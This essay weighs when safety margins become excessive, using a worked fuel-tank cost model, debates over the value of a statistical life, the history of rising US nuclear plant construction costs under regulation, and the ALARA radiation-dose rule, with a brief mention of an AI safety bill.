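# When Safety Margins Are Too Large: The Case Against Unlimited Protection, from Nuclear Power to AI

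## What it means for protection to be excessive

A safety margin is the distance between normal operation and the point where harm begins. If a fuel tank overflows at 10 metres and its operators never fill it past 8, the margin is 2 metres. The empty space is there in case a gauge sticks or a valve closes late, and the rest of the time it goes unused.

Organisations also keep reserves (or slack), which are any staff, stock, time and money beyond what normal operation needs. In *Human error*, the British psychologist James Reason (2000) looked at organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, among them air traffic control centres and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. They have to avoid disasters and also keep enough capacity for periods of very high demand, whenever those come. An air traffic control centre that can cope with its worst hour has more controllers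 than it needs in almost every other hour, so an accountant who visits at a quiet time will see people with little to do.

People disagree about how wide a safety margin should be, and about whether organisations and governments, left to themselves, tend to make it too narrow or too wide. Nobody proposes having no margin at all, such as by filling a tank to the brim or staffing a control centre for its quietest hour.

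### Production and protection

The usual view is that safety margins will be too narrow. Reason (1990) explained why in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*. Production and safety are compatible goals in the long run, but in the short run they compete for limited resources, and managers tend to favour production. They know roughly what they will get from spending on output and see the result quickly, whereas spending on safety changes only the probability of an accident. Because chance plays such a large part, a careful firm can still have an accident while a careless one goes years without. Feedback on safety is therefore sparse, mostly negative and often misleading, and it may become compelling only after a disaster. One of Reason's cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crew was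 short-handed and overworked, and management was pressing it to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

When protection works, people keep making small corrections and no accident happens, so their success draws no attention. Reason borrows the phrase "a dynamic non-event" to describe this. After a bad accident, spending on safety rises for a while. Then, according to *In Search of Safety*, a chapter of Reason's later book *The Human Contribution*, managers "forget to be afraid" and move the money back.

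The opposing claim starts from the same fact, that nobody can see the accidents a margin prevents, and infers that nobody can see when its last metre prevents none. The claim also has a political history. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, dates the growth of American risk regulation from the late 1950s, after which Congress created or strengthened several agencies for food and drugs, the environment and the workplace. Activists wanted more regulation of this kind, and opponents of the "riskless society" wanted less.

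Even safety specialists accept an upper limit on protection. The *Safety Management Manual*, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, writes for governments and companies, describes a "safety space" bounded by two risks. Spending too little on protection can lead to an accident, while spending too much can make the activity unprofitable and put the organisation at risk. Reason sets a similar limit, aiming for the most resistance to accidents that a firm can achieve while staying in business, rather than zero accidents. But a firm can waste a great deal on protection long before it goes bankrupt, so we need a stricter test than bankruptcy for when protection is excessive.

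### Where the next unit stops paying

Call the size of the safety margin *m*. It leaves a probability *p*(*m*) of an accident, which would cause a loss *L*, so the expected loss is *p*(*m*) × *L*. The margin also has a direct cost *c*(*m*), for equipment, staff and so on. And it gives up benefits *b*(*m*): the good that the precaution prevents or delays. This forgone benefit is easy to leave out, because nobody sends an invoice for it. The total burden is

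*T*(*m*) = *p*(*m*)*L* + *c*(*m*) + *b*(*m*)

and the best margin is the one that makes *T* smallest. At that point the fall in expected loss from one more unit just equals the unit's direct cost plus its forgone benefit:

−*p*′(*m*)*L* = *c*′(*m*) + *b*′(*m*)

A safety margin is excessive when its last unit prevents less harm than it causes, counting money spent and benefits lost as harm.

The numbers in this version of the fuel tank example are invented. With no empty space, the tank overflows in 8% of years, and each metre of margin halves that rate. An overflow costs $10 million. Each metre costs $20,000 a year in more frequent deliveries, plus $40,000 a year in lost profit on fuel the depot could have stored and sold.

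| Margin (metres) | Chance of overflow per year | Expected loss per year | Fall in expected loss from this metre | Cost of this metre (direct + forgone) | Total burden per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | $800,000 | – | – | $800,000 |
| 1 | 4% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| 2 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $320,000 |
| 3 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $280,000 |
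| 4 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $290,000 |
| 5 | 0.25% | $25,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 | $325,000 |

The third metre costs $60,000 and saves $100,000 a year. The fourth also costs $60,000 but saves only $50,000, so the depot should stop at three metres, where the total cost is lowest.

The best margin depends on the size of the loss, *L*. If an overflow would cost only $2 million, the second metre fails the test and the best margin is one metre. If it would cost $40 million, the best margin is five metres. Because each metre halves the probability of an overflow in this example, every doubling of *L* adds one metre to the best margin. Two people whose estimates of *L* differ by a factor of ten will choose margins three or four metres apart, even if they agree about everything else.

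The five-metre margin in the table is excessive but still far better than no margin ($325,000 a year against $800,000). So showing that a precaution saves lives does not establish that its last increment is worth having, and a precaution should not be scrapped just because it is excessive. A margin two metres too wide costs the depot an extra $45,000 a year, compared with $180,000 for one two metres too narrow, so a manager who is unsure of the right width should err upwards. That advice depends on the extra metres staying cheap, and it might no longer hold if each one cost much more than the one before.

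The test also assumes that each unit of protection helps less than the last, which isn't true of flood walls. A wall one metre lower than the flood may stop almost nothing, so the final metre provides most of the protection. A planner therefore has to compare totals, not just look at the next unit. The model also assumes that somebody knows *p* and *L*, which are hard to estimate for very rare catastrophes. Any harm a precaution causes should be counted along with its cost.

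### Putting a price on a death

Fuel and clean-up have market prices. If an overflow may also kill people, *L* must include a figure for deaths. Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, using surveys and everyday choices like taking a safer job or paying more for a safer car. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives a simple example. If people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million.

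The real American figure is much higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, calls the VSL the most influential single parameter in calculating the benefits of regulation. For example, in the tank case, two expected deaths per overflow at that value would add $28.4 million to the $10 million loss and move the best margin from three metres to five.

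The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman reject the whole procedure in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002). They point out that nobody can buy the right to kill a person for $6.3 million, the value of a life they cite from that time. Defenders answer that the figure is a price for small risks, not for lives. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that if a life has no finite price, neither does a millionth of one. They add that wage studies and surveys cover only people's own risks, and so miss what people would pay for the safety of others. They also argue that equal risks don't always deserve equal treatment. A day's skiing, a day's work in construction and drinking 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old American limit all carry about the same risk of death, a little under one in a million. The skier chooses the risk freely and the builder more or less does, but the water drinker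 doesn't choose it at all.

The usual reply is that choosing a margin implies a price even if nobody has discussed one. Suppose an overflow would kill exactly one person and do no other damage. If a depot's managers pay $60,000 a year for the third metre of margin, which cuts the risk by one percentage point, their choice makes sense only if preventing the death is worth at least $6 million. If they then decline the fourth metre, which would cut the risk by another half a point for the same price, they are treating prevention as worth less than $12 million. They could avoid implying any such limit only by adding metres until the tank was empty.

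It seems right that no one can choose a safety margin without putting a price on the harm. But this doesn't establish that $14.2 million is the correct price, or that one figure should cover both skiers and people drinking tap water.

A recent American decision is a good example of what happens when the price goes missing from one side only. On 12 January 2026, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program recorded in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Its reason was that the old figures had given the public "false precision". It still estimates what the rules cost industry. Viscusi, who helped to develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Matthew Daly of the Associated Press that using a zero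 value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". The agency answered that declining to monetise an effect is not the same as ignoring it. In principle that is true. But Resources for the Future noted that the agency's analysis gave only six lines to the uncertainty in its cost figures, and argued that counting costs alone tilts the result towards weaker rules. Heinzerling and Ackerman wanted to drop the prices in order to protect people better. (They would have dropped the cost-benefit calculation along with them, so the EPA's decision is not a fair trial of their view.)

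### Too much, the wrong kind, or the wrong payer

People who call a precaution excessive may have quite different faults in mind, and the remedies differ as well.

Protection is excessive in the table when a further step costs more than it saves, as the fourth metre does, and the remedy is to remove that step. Those who think governments make this mistake on a large scale often cite lists of what various rules cost per year of life saved. Heinzerling and Ackerman reprint part of one, from 1995, that runs from zero to $99 billion. Some entries look like steps in the tank table. A dioxin limit for pulp mills costs $4.5 million per year of life saved, and tightening a limit for paper mills from 5 to 3 costs $7.5 million. A study that drew on the same data concluded that the United States could save as many as 60,000 more lives a year, for the same money, by shifting it to cheaper measures. John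 Graham, who went on to run the White House office that reviews regulations, called the existing pattern "statistical murder". But Heinzerling and Ackerman point out that the government had never even proposed any of the pollution controls in the part they reprint. Such a list is therefore poor evidence that a government has wasted money on safety, though it is evidence that one could.

The wrong kind of protection can be a problem at any level of spending. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan came close to a meltdown, and part of its core melted, when a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which retells the case, ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe. Removing the hazard, for instance by switching to a harmless material,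 works better. Reason had noticed a related problem, that layered defences make a plant harder for its operators to understand. The Fermi reactor may have needed the same safety budget, or a larger one, spent on something else, so the accident doesn't show that the budget was too large.

The margin each party wants depends on how much it stands to lose and how much it pays for protection. Suppose that $8 million of the $10 million loss would fall on a village next to the depot, and only $2 million on the company. If the company counts only its own losses, it will want one metre. The villagers pay nothing for the metres, so they will want as many as they can get. Three metres is still best for the two together, and the company would choose it if the law made it liable for the village's losses. A milder version of this problem arises when a safety rule raises prices, since poor households may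 then pay more for a small reduction in risk than they would have chosen to. Heinzerling and Ackerman's point about consent also applies, because a total in dollars doesn't show whether the people who bear a risk, or pay to reduce it, ever agreed to do so.

### Trial and error

In the table, a metre of margin has a fixed effect, known in advance. But the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that people have to discover what is safe by taking risks. He opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a thing until someone has shown that it will do no harm. In ordinary trial and error, a great many people try small things, some of them get hurt, and the rest learn. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, quotes Wildavsky's phrase for this, "interrogating the unknown", and his verdict that the opposite strategy, anticipation,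 is "based on a fear of regret". Anticipation means trying to predict dangers and avoid them beforehand. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unforeseen harm and come out better prepared.

The tank example illustrates his point. Suppose a few minor spills lead the operators to build a better gauge, which halves the chance of an overflow at every margin. The best margin then falls from three metres to two, where the chance of an overflow is still 1% a year and the depot is $60,000 a year better off. A rule strict enough to prevent the minor spills would also have kept the operators from building the gauge, and nobody would have known about the lost improvement.

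The other half of the argument is about wealth. Richer people eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often, so a rule that makes a country poorer may also cause deaths. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, reports the minimum test that Wildavsky drew from this, which is that a rule must save more people than it kills. The principle is hard to dispute but harder to apply, because the money a firm saves when a rule is removed does not automatically pay for anyone's medical care. The same doubt applies to the 60,000 lives, which depend on someone actually moving the money.

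Trial and error works when people survive the error, notice it and can trace it to its cause. If a chemical causes cancer thirty years later, people may not notice the harm or connect it to the chemical. If a single error is irreversible, they can't try again. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, but held that resilience is *usually* the better strategy. People can still disagree widely about the exceptions, and they now disagree about AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cited the first page of *Searching for Safety* against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that the bill relied on a government committee to choose the right safety measures. This is a reasonable use of Wildavsky if AI failures are mostly small and frequent, but it will do little to persuade anyone who expects the first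 serious failure to be irreversible.

Wide margins can also help people learn by trial and error. *In Search of Safety* recommends collecting near misses, or "free lessons", and compares them to vaccines because they prepare an organisation for something worse without doing it lasting harm. If the rule is to stop filling the tank at 7 metres and somebody fills it to 8.5, the operators can learn from the mistake without a spill, provided somebody records it. With no margin, the same mistake would have spilled fuel.

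## How safety rules accumulate: the rising cost of American nuclear plants

People usually respond to a near miss by writing a rule. If the operators of the fuel tank find it filled to 8.5 metres one morning, they may lower the permitted level, add a second gauge reading and have a supervisor sign for it. Each step is sensible at the time. Critics of safety regulation object that such steps nearly always go in one direction, so after twenty or thirty years the margin may be far wider than anyone would have chosen. They call this the regulatory ratchet, because safety rules are easier to add or tighten than to remove or relax.

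Critics of large safety margins usually cite the American nuclear power plant. The Energy Information Administration (1986), in *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, put the cost of plants started in 1966–67 at about $700 per kilowatt of capacity and that of plants started in 1974–75 at about $3,100, both in 1982 dollars. People agree that costs rose steeply, but they dispute how much of the rise came from safety rules and whether the rules were worth it.

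### Why rules are easier to add than to remove

The ratchet starts when an accident, a near miss or a new worry leads to a rule. Later, someone may learn that the rule is stricter than necessary. In the tank example, a better gauge halved the chance of an overflow and moved the best margin from three metres to two. Going back to two metres would save the depot $10,000 a year on balance, but would also double the chance of an overflow, from 0.5% to 1%. The official who approves the change gets none of the $10,000, but can be blamed for signing the approval if the tank then overflows. If the official leaves the rule alone, nobody will ask about the fuel that the depot could have stored and sold.

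The depot may not push hard to relax the rule either. It has already paid for the procedures, its competitors have to follow the same rule, and no company likes to ask in public for less safety. So the rule stays, and after the next incident people ask what to add to it.

American nuclear regulation in the 1970s fits this account fairly well. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how an alliance of electric utilities, a friendly congressional committee and the Atomic Energy Commission broke up. The commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it so that promotion would not compromise safety, and in 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. This removed a real conflict of interest, but it also made the regulator answerable for accidents and not for lost electricity generation.

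The rules were already multiplying in the early 1970s. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to write its own environmental statement for each plant, and licensing stopped for 18 months. The average wait for an operating licence was 21 months for applicants who received one before the ruling and 82 months for those who applied after it. The commission's staff issued 36 new guides to the design and construction rules in 1973 alone, and the staff of its successor, the NRC, revised 30 in 1978.

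Was it true that rules never loosened? Benson found that the staff withdrew a substantial number of guides in 1981, 1991 and 2010. But they sometimes withdrew a guide because a binding regulation had replaced it, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of loosening. The count of new guides is imperfect evidence of tightening too, since the guides were only advice and many of the early ones explained rules that already existed. It seems safer to say that American nuclear rules tightened much more easily than they loosened. (The NRC now has to justify the changes it imposes on existing plants, and radiation limits have a ratchet of their own in the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable".)

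### Changing a plant while building it

A new rule costs least to meet before construction begins. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of a book defending nuclear energy, the physicist Bernard Cohen (1990) distinguishes the ratchet from "regulatory turbulence", his term for rule changes that arrive during construction. He describes buildings whose walls were already standing when new rules required more equipment inside them. Engineers had to redo the drawings, and crews had to move pipes and cables they had just installed and sometimes chip out concrete.

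The new rules made small problems slower to fix. Normally, a supervisor who found a pipe in the way of a valve would have moved the pipe a few inches. Now the supervisor had to ask the head office, where engineers reran their calculations for vibration and earthquakes while the welders and pipefitters waited for hours on full pay. Some builders also added features because they expected the regulator to require them, but it never did.

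Interest also raises the cost, because a utility borrows to build and earns nothing until the plant runs. At 15% a year, a salary paid 12 years before opening costs the utility about five times its original amount. Cohen estimated that delaying a plant's completion typically cost more than a million dollars a day. At that rate, a $10 million piece of equipment that delays the opening by two months costs about $70 million, not counting any rework.

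Figures utilities reported to the government show how much of the cost appeared after work had begun. The table gives "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it in one night, with no interest or price rises.

| Construction start | Estimated cost at the start ($ per kW) | Actual cost ($ per kW) | Estimated time (months) | Actual time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
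| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

*Costs in 1982 dollars. Eight plants in the last two groups were still about 90% complete. Source: Energy Information Administration.*

Planners' initial cost estimates roughly doubled between the 1966–67 and 1974–75 groups of plants. Overruns grew much faster, from about $325 to about $1,730 per kilowatt. Some of the overruns must be due to optimism, because even the earliest plants cost twice their estimates.

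The Energy Information Administration also found that, other things being equal, a plant that took 1% longer to build had a 1.2% higher overnight cost. Overnight costs exclude interest, so interest can't explain the link. The agency thought that a long construction period was a proxy for things it could not measure, such as design changes, idle workers, low morale, and safety equipment that builders had to add late. It also described how, when rules keep changing, a slow project goes through more of the changes, and the rework each one causes delays the project further.

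### Cohen's fourfold estimate

Cohen concluded that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant. Large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size finished in 1983 cost $1.7 billion on average. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 2.2 over that period, so the real cost rose by a factor of about 4.5.

He reached his figure of a fourfold increase by multiplying two doublings. The time needed to build a plant went from 7 years in 1971 to 12 years in 1980, which by his reckoning roughly doubled its final cost through interest and rising prices. Over the same period, the cost of labour and materials also about doubled after inflation, according to a database that the firm United Engineers kept for the US Department of Energy. According to a study he cited in support, new requirements between the early and late 1970s raised the amount of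 steel in a plant of given output by 41%, concrete by 27%, piping by 50% and electrical cable by 36%.

The doubling he attributes to delay is doubtful. His multiplier for interest and rising prices rose from 1.45 for a plant begun in 1973 to 3.2 for one begun in 1980. But the inflation rate behind those figures also rose, from 4% to 12%, so longer construction can't account for all of the change. High interest is also less of a burden when inflation is shrinking the debt. The Energy Information Administration, which worked in constant dollars, noted that the real interest rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. It too found that total costs had risen a little more than fourfold, but it attributed only a quarter of the increase to interest and other effects of time, and the rest to the use of more labour, materials and equipment.

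Cohen also blamed regulation for both doublings, but his own chapter contains the best evidence against this. United Engineers kept separate figures for the median plant and for a small group of "best experience" plants, which had the lowest costs. All the plants were under the same regulator and used the same materials, bought at the same prices. Yet from 1976 to 1988 the median plant's cost rose by 13.6% a year and the best plants' cost by 8.4%. General inflation was 5.7% a year, and the cost of coal plants rose by 7.7%. Over twelve years, those rates would make the median plant more than twice as expensive in real terms, the best plants about a third more expensive and coal plants a quarter more. By 1987 labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the median plant and $660 at the best plants. On-site supervision cost almost five times as much at the median plant as at the best plants.

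Cohen knew this and answered that rule changes affected some plants more than others, such as those with small containment buildings, where extra equipment was hard to fit in. Some builders stayed in close contact with the NRC and saw new rules coming, while others, he thought, coped badly and spent lavishly. This is plausible, but it means that changing rules and weak management together produced the extra cost, whereas the fourfold figure attributes all of it to regulation.

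### The same design, at a higher price

Most American plants were custom-built, which might help explain why costs rose, but costs also rose among plants that shared a standard reactor design. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied data on 107 American plants. Cost guidelines for new reactors commonly assume that each doubling of installed capacity will cut costs by a few per cent, but in the American record each doubling multiplied costs by about 2.15. Costs rose within each of the four standard designs with the most capacity, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The overall rise therefore didn't come from mixing together designs whose own costs were falling. Plants that shared a reactor design still differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that standardisation is useless.

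They next divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as head-office engineers, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

The 72% includes costs from both regulation and bad management, so it doesn't measure either one alone. A rule that requires a thicker pipe raises direct costs, but if the rule requires proof that the right pipe was chosen, welded and inspected, the cost is recorded under engineering and supervision. The cost of a disorganised building site is recorded there too. The 1988 edition of the same database lists a mixture of causes: the spread of safety rules, the way builders reacted to them, rework, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and the poor morale that resulted from all of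 these.

To get closer to causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues took a single structure, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. The cost of putting a volume *V* of concrete or steel in place is roughly

*V* × (*p* + *w*/*r*)

where *p* is the price of the material, *w* the hourly wage, and *r* the volume that one worker puts in place in an hour. If *r* falls by half, the labour cost doubles. Between 1976 and 1987 the building's design stayed the same but *r* fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Between 1987 and 2017 the American firm Westinghouse brought in a new design with a free-standing steel shell five times as thick.

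When several quantities change at once, the researchers divide the cost increase between them in proportion to the logarithms of the changes. Suppose wages rise by 50% and crews complete 25% less work per hour. The labour cost then doubles (1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2), and they would attribute about 58% of the increase to wages and 42% to slower work.

This shows that the crews slowed down, but explaining why depends on judgement. The researchers used patents, journal articles, surveys of workers and their own knowledge of engineering to assign each change to one or more broader causes. They linked the slowdown of 1976–87 to interference from safety work (the effect of NRC inspectors and other safety staff on the flow of construction), research and development, and "worsening despite doing" (their name for problems like low morale and missing tools). From 1976 to 2017, safety interference accounted for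 roughly 30% of the building's cost increase and research and development for another 30%, leaving about 40% for worsening despite doing.

The 30% could easily understate what safety rules cost. The researchers counted quality assurance programmes under research and development, although builders set them up because the NRC required more documentation. They also counted the new design's dimensions there, although safety was one of the reasons for the design. If constant rule changes lowered morale, they counted that cost under "worsening despite doing".

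It could also be too high. In one survey, workers were idle for about three quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor organisation, such as missing materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. Productivity in American construction as a whole also fell, by about 14%. If these causes explain more of the slowdown, the inspectors explain less of it.

The 30% figure applies to the direct cost of one building, which came to 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The researchers think, reasonably, that other concrete and steel structures have a similar history, but the figure does not measure how much of the whole plant's cost increase regulation caused.

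### Managers, designers and regulators

The Energy Information Administration tried to separate the effects of regulation and management on the cost of the whole plant, but could not because the number of rules and the industry's experience both grew steadily over time. It did find one large difference that regulation does not explain. Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less in real terms than those that hired an outside manager, and only the first group's costs fell with experience.

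Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modeled the same problem in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They compared United Engineers' well-run plant of 1987, which cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, with the median plant, which cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. With interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. In their model, the design and management team accounts for 40.6% of the gap, construction subcontractors for 26.1%, the regulator for 22.2% and equipment suppliers for 11.2%.

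The regulator's 22.2% share depends largely on how the model treats rework caused by starting construction before the design is complete. The researchers attribute all of it to the NRC because the agency often ordered design changes in that era. But the industry habitually started with unfinished designs, and critics have long blamed that practice for delays. If some of the rework was the builders' own fault, 22.2% is too high.

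The comparison also leaves out any cost that the rules of 1987 added to every plant, and this omission matters more for the ratchet. The well-run plant had to meet those rules too, so the baseline already includes that cost. The 22.2% estimate concerns cost differences between plants in the same year, but Cohen wanted to know why all of them cost more than plants had fifteen years earlier.

### Costs in other countries

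If the American ratchet was to blame, countries with different regulators should have had different costs. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Nordhaus went further in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power. He argued that the evidence for dramatic escalation came entirely from the United States, where costs "went through the roof" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

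Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected nearly all of this. They objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which hides the price of slow construction, and that the French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering and other costs. Their main objection was that the original paper's graphs showed costs falling in the modern era only in South Korea, and the Korean figures came from the national utility, without an independent audit. They agreed that Three Mile Island had raised American costs, partly through new rules, but pointed out that 40% of cancellations of American nuclear projects came before the accident.

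The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that usually opposes regulation, notes that costs also rose in France, Canada and West Germany from the 1970s into the 1980s, though less steeply than in the United States. So the United States shared some of the causes of rising costs with other countries, but additional factors made its increase steeper.

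South Korea and China are the hopeful cases. Builders there and in Japan have finished reactors faster than the global median since 1990, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues, who add that independently verified cost figures from these countries are largely missing. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists China among the places that now build predictably and at reasonable cost, and Korea among those that did so in the past. Neither record isolates the effect of safety rules, because both countries also have building practices that others could copy without relaxing any rule. *Not Dead Yet*, from the Breakthrough Institute, points out that they build long series of mature designs. Forsyth and colleagues credit their practice of giving most of the work to a single organisation, which leaves fewer firms to blame and sue each other.

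### What the rules were answering

Charles Komanoff, an American energy economist and a critic of the industry's forecasts, agreed with Cohen on much of this. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, he estimated that real costs had grown sixfold and attributed the growth to the greater complexity and scope of new reactors and to closer surveillance by regulators. He and Cohen could still disagree about whether this expensive regulation was excessive, since that depends on what it prevented.

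Cohen held that the extra spending prevented very little. Regulators from 1967 to 1973 had considered the plants being built then safe enough, and he thought no later technical discovery required more spending, except the lessons of Three Mile Island, which added only a few per cent to costs.

This account leaves out the fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam that sealed a passage for electric cables. The fire spread along the cables and disabled several safety systems at once. The plant had spare systems, as the rules required, but a spare is of little use if its cables burn along with those of the system it backs up. The obvious remedies are to run the cables by separate routes, put barriers between them and write rules requiring builders to do both. These remedies also require more cable, one of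 the growing quantities on Cohen's list.

The Regulatory Assistance Project (2008), an organisation that advises energy regulators, lists the fire with other problems discovered in the period: design shortcomings in emergency cooling systems (found in 1971), failures in the metal cladding around the fuel, and cracks in pipes. So regulators in the early 1970s were satisfied partly because they had not yet found out what was wrong.

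Cohen had a stronger case when he complained that regulators responded to new knowledge only by tightening rules. Research in the late 1970s found that emergency cooling worked better than expected, and that radioactive iodine behaved less dangerously in water than experts had assumed. Regulators should have responded to the fire by tightening the rules on cables, and to the cooling research by looking for cooling rules to relax.

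He also blamed activists who dragged out licensing hearings, and told of an impostor with invented doctorates who testified against the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Benson reports a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, who sorted the objections that opponents raised in hearings on construction permits. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections. Procedural objections made no measurable difference to how long a case took, whereas objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with an extra 11 months. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the NRC staff's own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe, and that proposals to speed up licensing might therefore threaten safety.

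### Did the added rules buy safety?

Benson looked for an answer in the reports that operators must file when something goes wrong, such as an unexpected shutdown or a malfunctioning safety system. He used monthly counts for 115 reactors from 1984, when the reporting rules became uniform, to 2020. Because standards changed over time, he compared reactors within the same year and adjusted for age, size, the experience of the builders and the politics of the state.

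Reactors that had waited longer for their operating licence had fewer incidents. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer incident reports. The average review became almost four times as long after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and an increase of that size would correspond to 42% fewer reports. The result held in several alternative versions of the analysis.

This evidence supports the defenders of strict licensing, but it has limits, most of which Benson points out. He doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. Staff reviewed operating licences while plants were still under construction, so a long review may partly reflect a slow project. Most of the reported events are minor. Other kinds of scrutiny had no visible benefit: longer reviews for the construction permit, objections by state governments, and more required amendments to a utility's safety analysis.

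The study also can't test the ratchet directly. Two reactors licensed in the same years faced the same new rules, so comparing them can't show what those rules achieved. One of Benson's side results comes closer, since reactors that entered service later, and so had to meet stricter rules from the start, did not report fewer incidents than older ones. This could support Cohen's argument, but regulators sometimes applied new rules to old plants as well, as they did with emergency cooling, and a rule that improves every plant leaves no difference between old and new. Meanwhile, a typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. The NRC relaxed the reporting rules somewhat in 2001, but most of the drop came earlier, so operators seem to have become much better at running their existing plants.

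A rough calculation shows how much the rules would have had to reduce the risk of an accident to justify their cost. Suppose, as a guess, that they account for a third of the $1,800 per kilowatt by which overnight costs rose. For a plant of a million kilowatts, that is $600 million in 1982 dollars, or about $2 billion today. If a severe accident would cost $200 billion, the rules were worth the money only if they cut the chance of one over the plant's whole life by at least one percentage point. The required cut would be four points if an accident cost $50 billion, and 0.4 points if it cost $500 billion. We can't tell from counts of minor incidents whether the rules achieved cuts of any of these sizes. Benson suggests looking next at the rarer events that could have led to a serious accident, though there are so few of them that the estimate would be rough.

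## Duties with no stopping point: radiation doses and the word "reasonable"

A builder who must put a fire barrier between two cables has complied once the barrier is up and an inspector has looked at it. American nuclear operators also have a duty with no fixed endpoint. They must keep everyone's radiation dose within a legal limit, and then keep reducing it below that limit as far as is reasonable. This duty is called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", and its critics think it produces safety margins that can only grow.

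The American unit of dose is the rem, which measures absorbed radiation adjusted for the harm it does to the body. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem (thousandths of a rem), and natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year. The annual legal limit is 5 rem for radiation workers and 100 millirem for members of the public. In the fuel tank example, a limit would be a line on the gauge, and ALARA would be an instruction to stay as far below that line as you reasonably can.

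### How a straight line leads to ALARA

Some effects of radiation, such as skin burns, appear only above a certain dose. A regulator can set a limit safely below that dose and be confident that nobody will suffer the effect. Cancer seems to be different, because a larger dose makes the disease more likely rather than more severe. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that the likelihood rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. In a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC used a coefficient of 5 in 10,000 per rem:

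extra risk of fatal cancer = 0.0005 × dose in rem

Someone who received the full public limit every year for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem, which carries an extra risk of 0.35%. The average American's risk of dying from cancer is already about 20%.

Much of the evidence for the straight line comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, whose cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, any effect is too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 1 rem. LNT predicts 50 extra cancer deaths, on top of the 20,000 that would happen anyway. But the 20,000 would typically vary by more than 100 by chance, so nobody could detect the extra 50.

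The true risk at low doses may be smaller than the line implies, since cells can repair some damage to their DNA. A few scientists even hold that low doses are good for people. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions that relied on this idea, for lack of compelling evidence. But two large, continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). LNT looks like a sensible working assumption, though nobody has proved it at the doses most rules cover.

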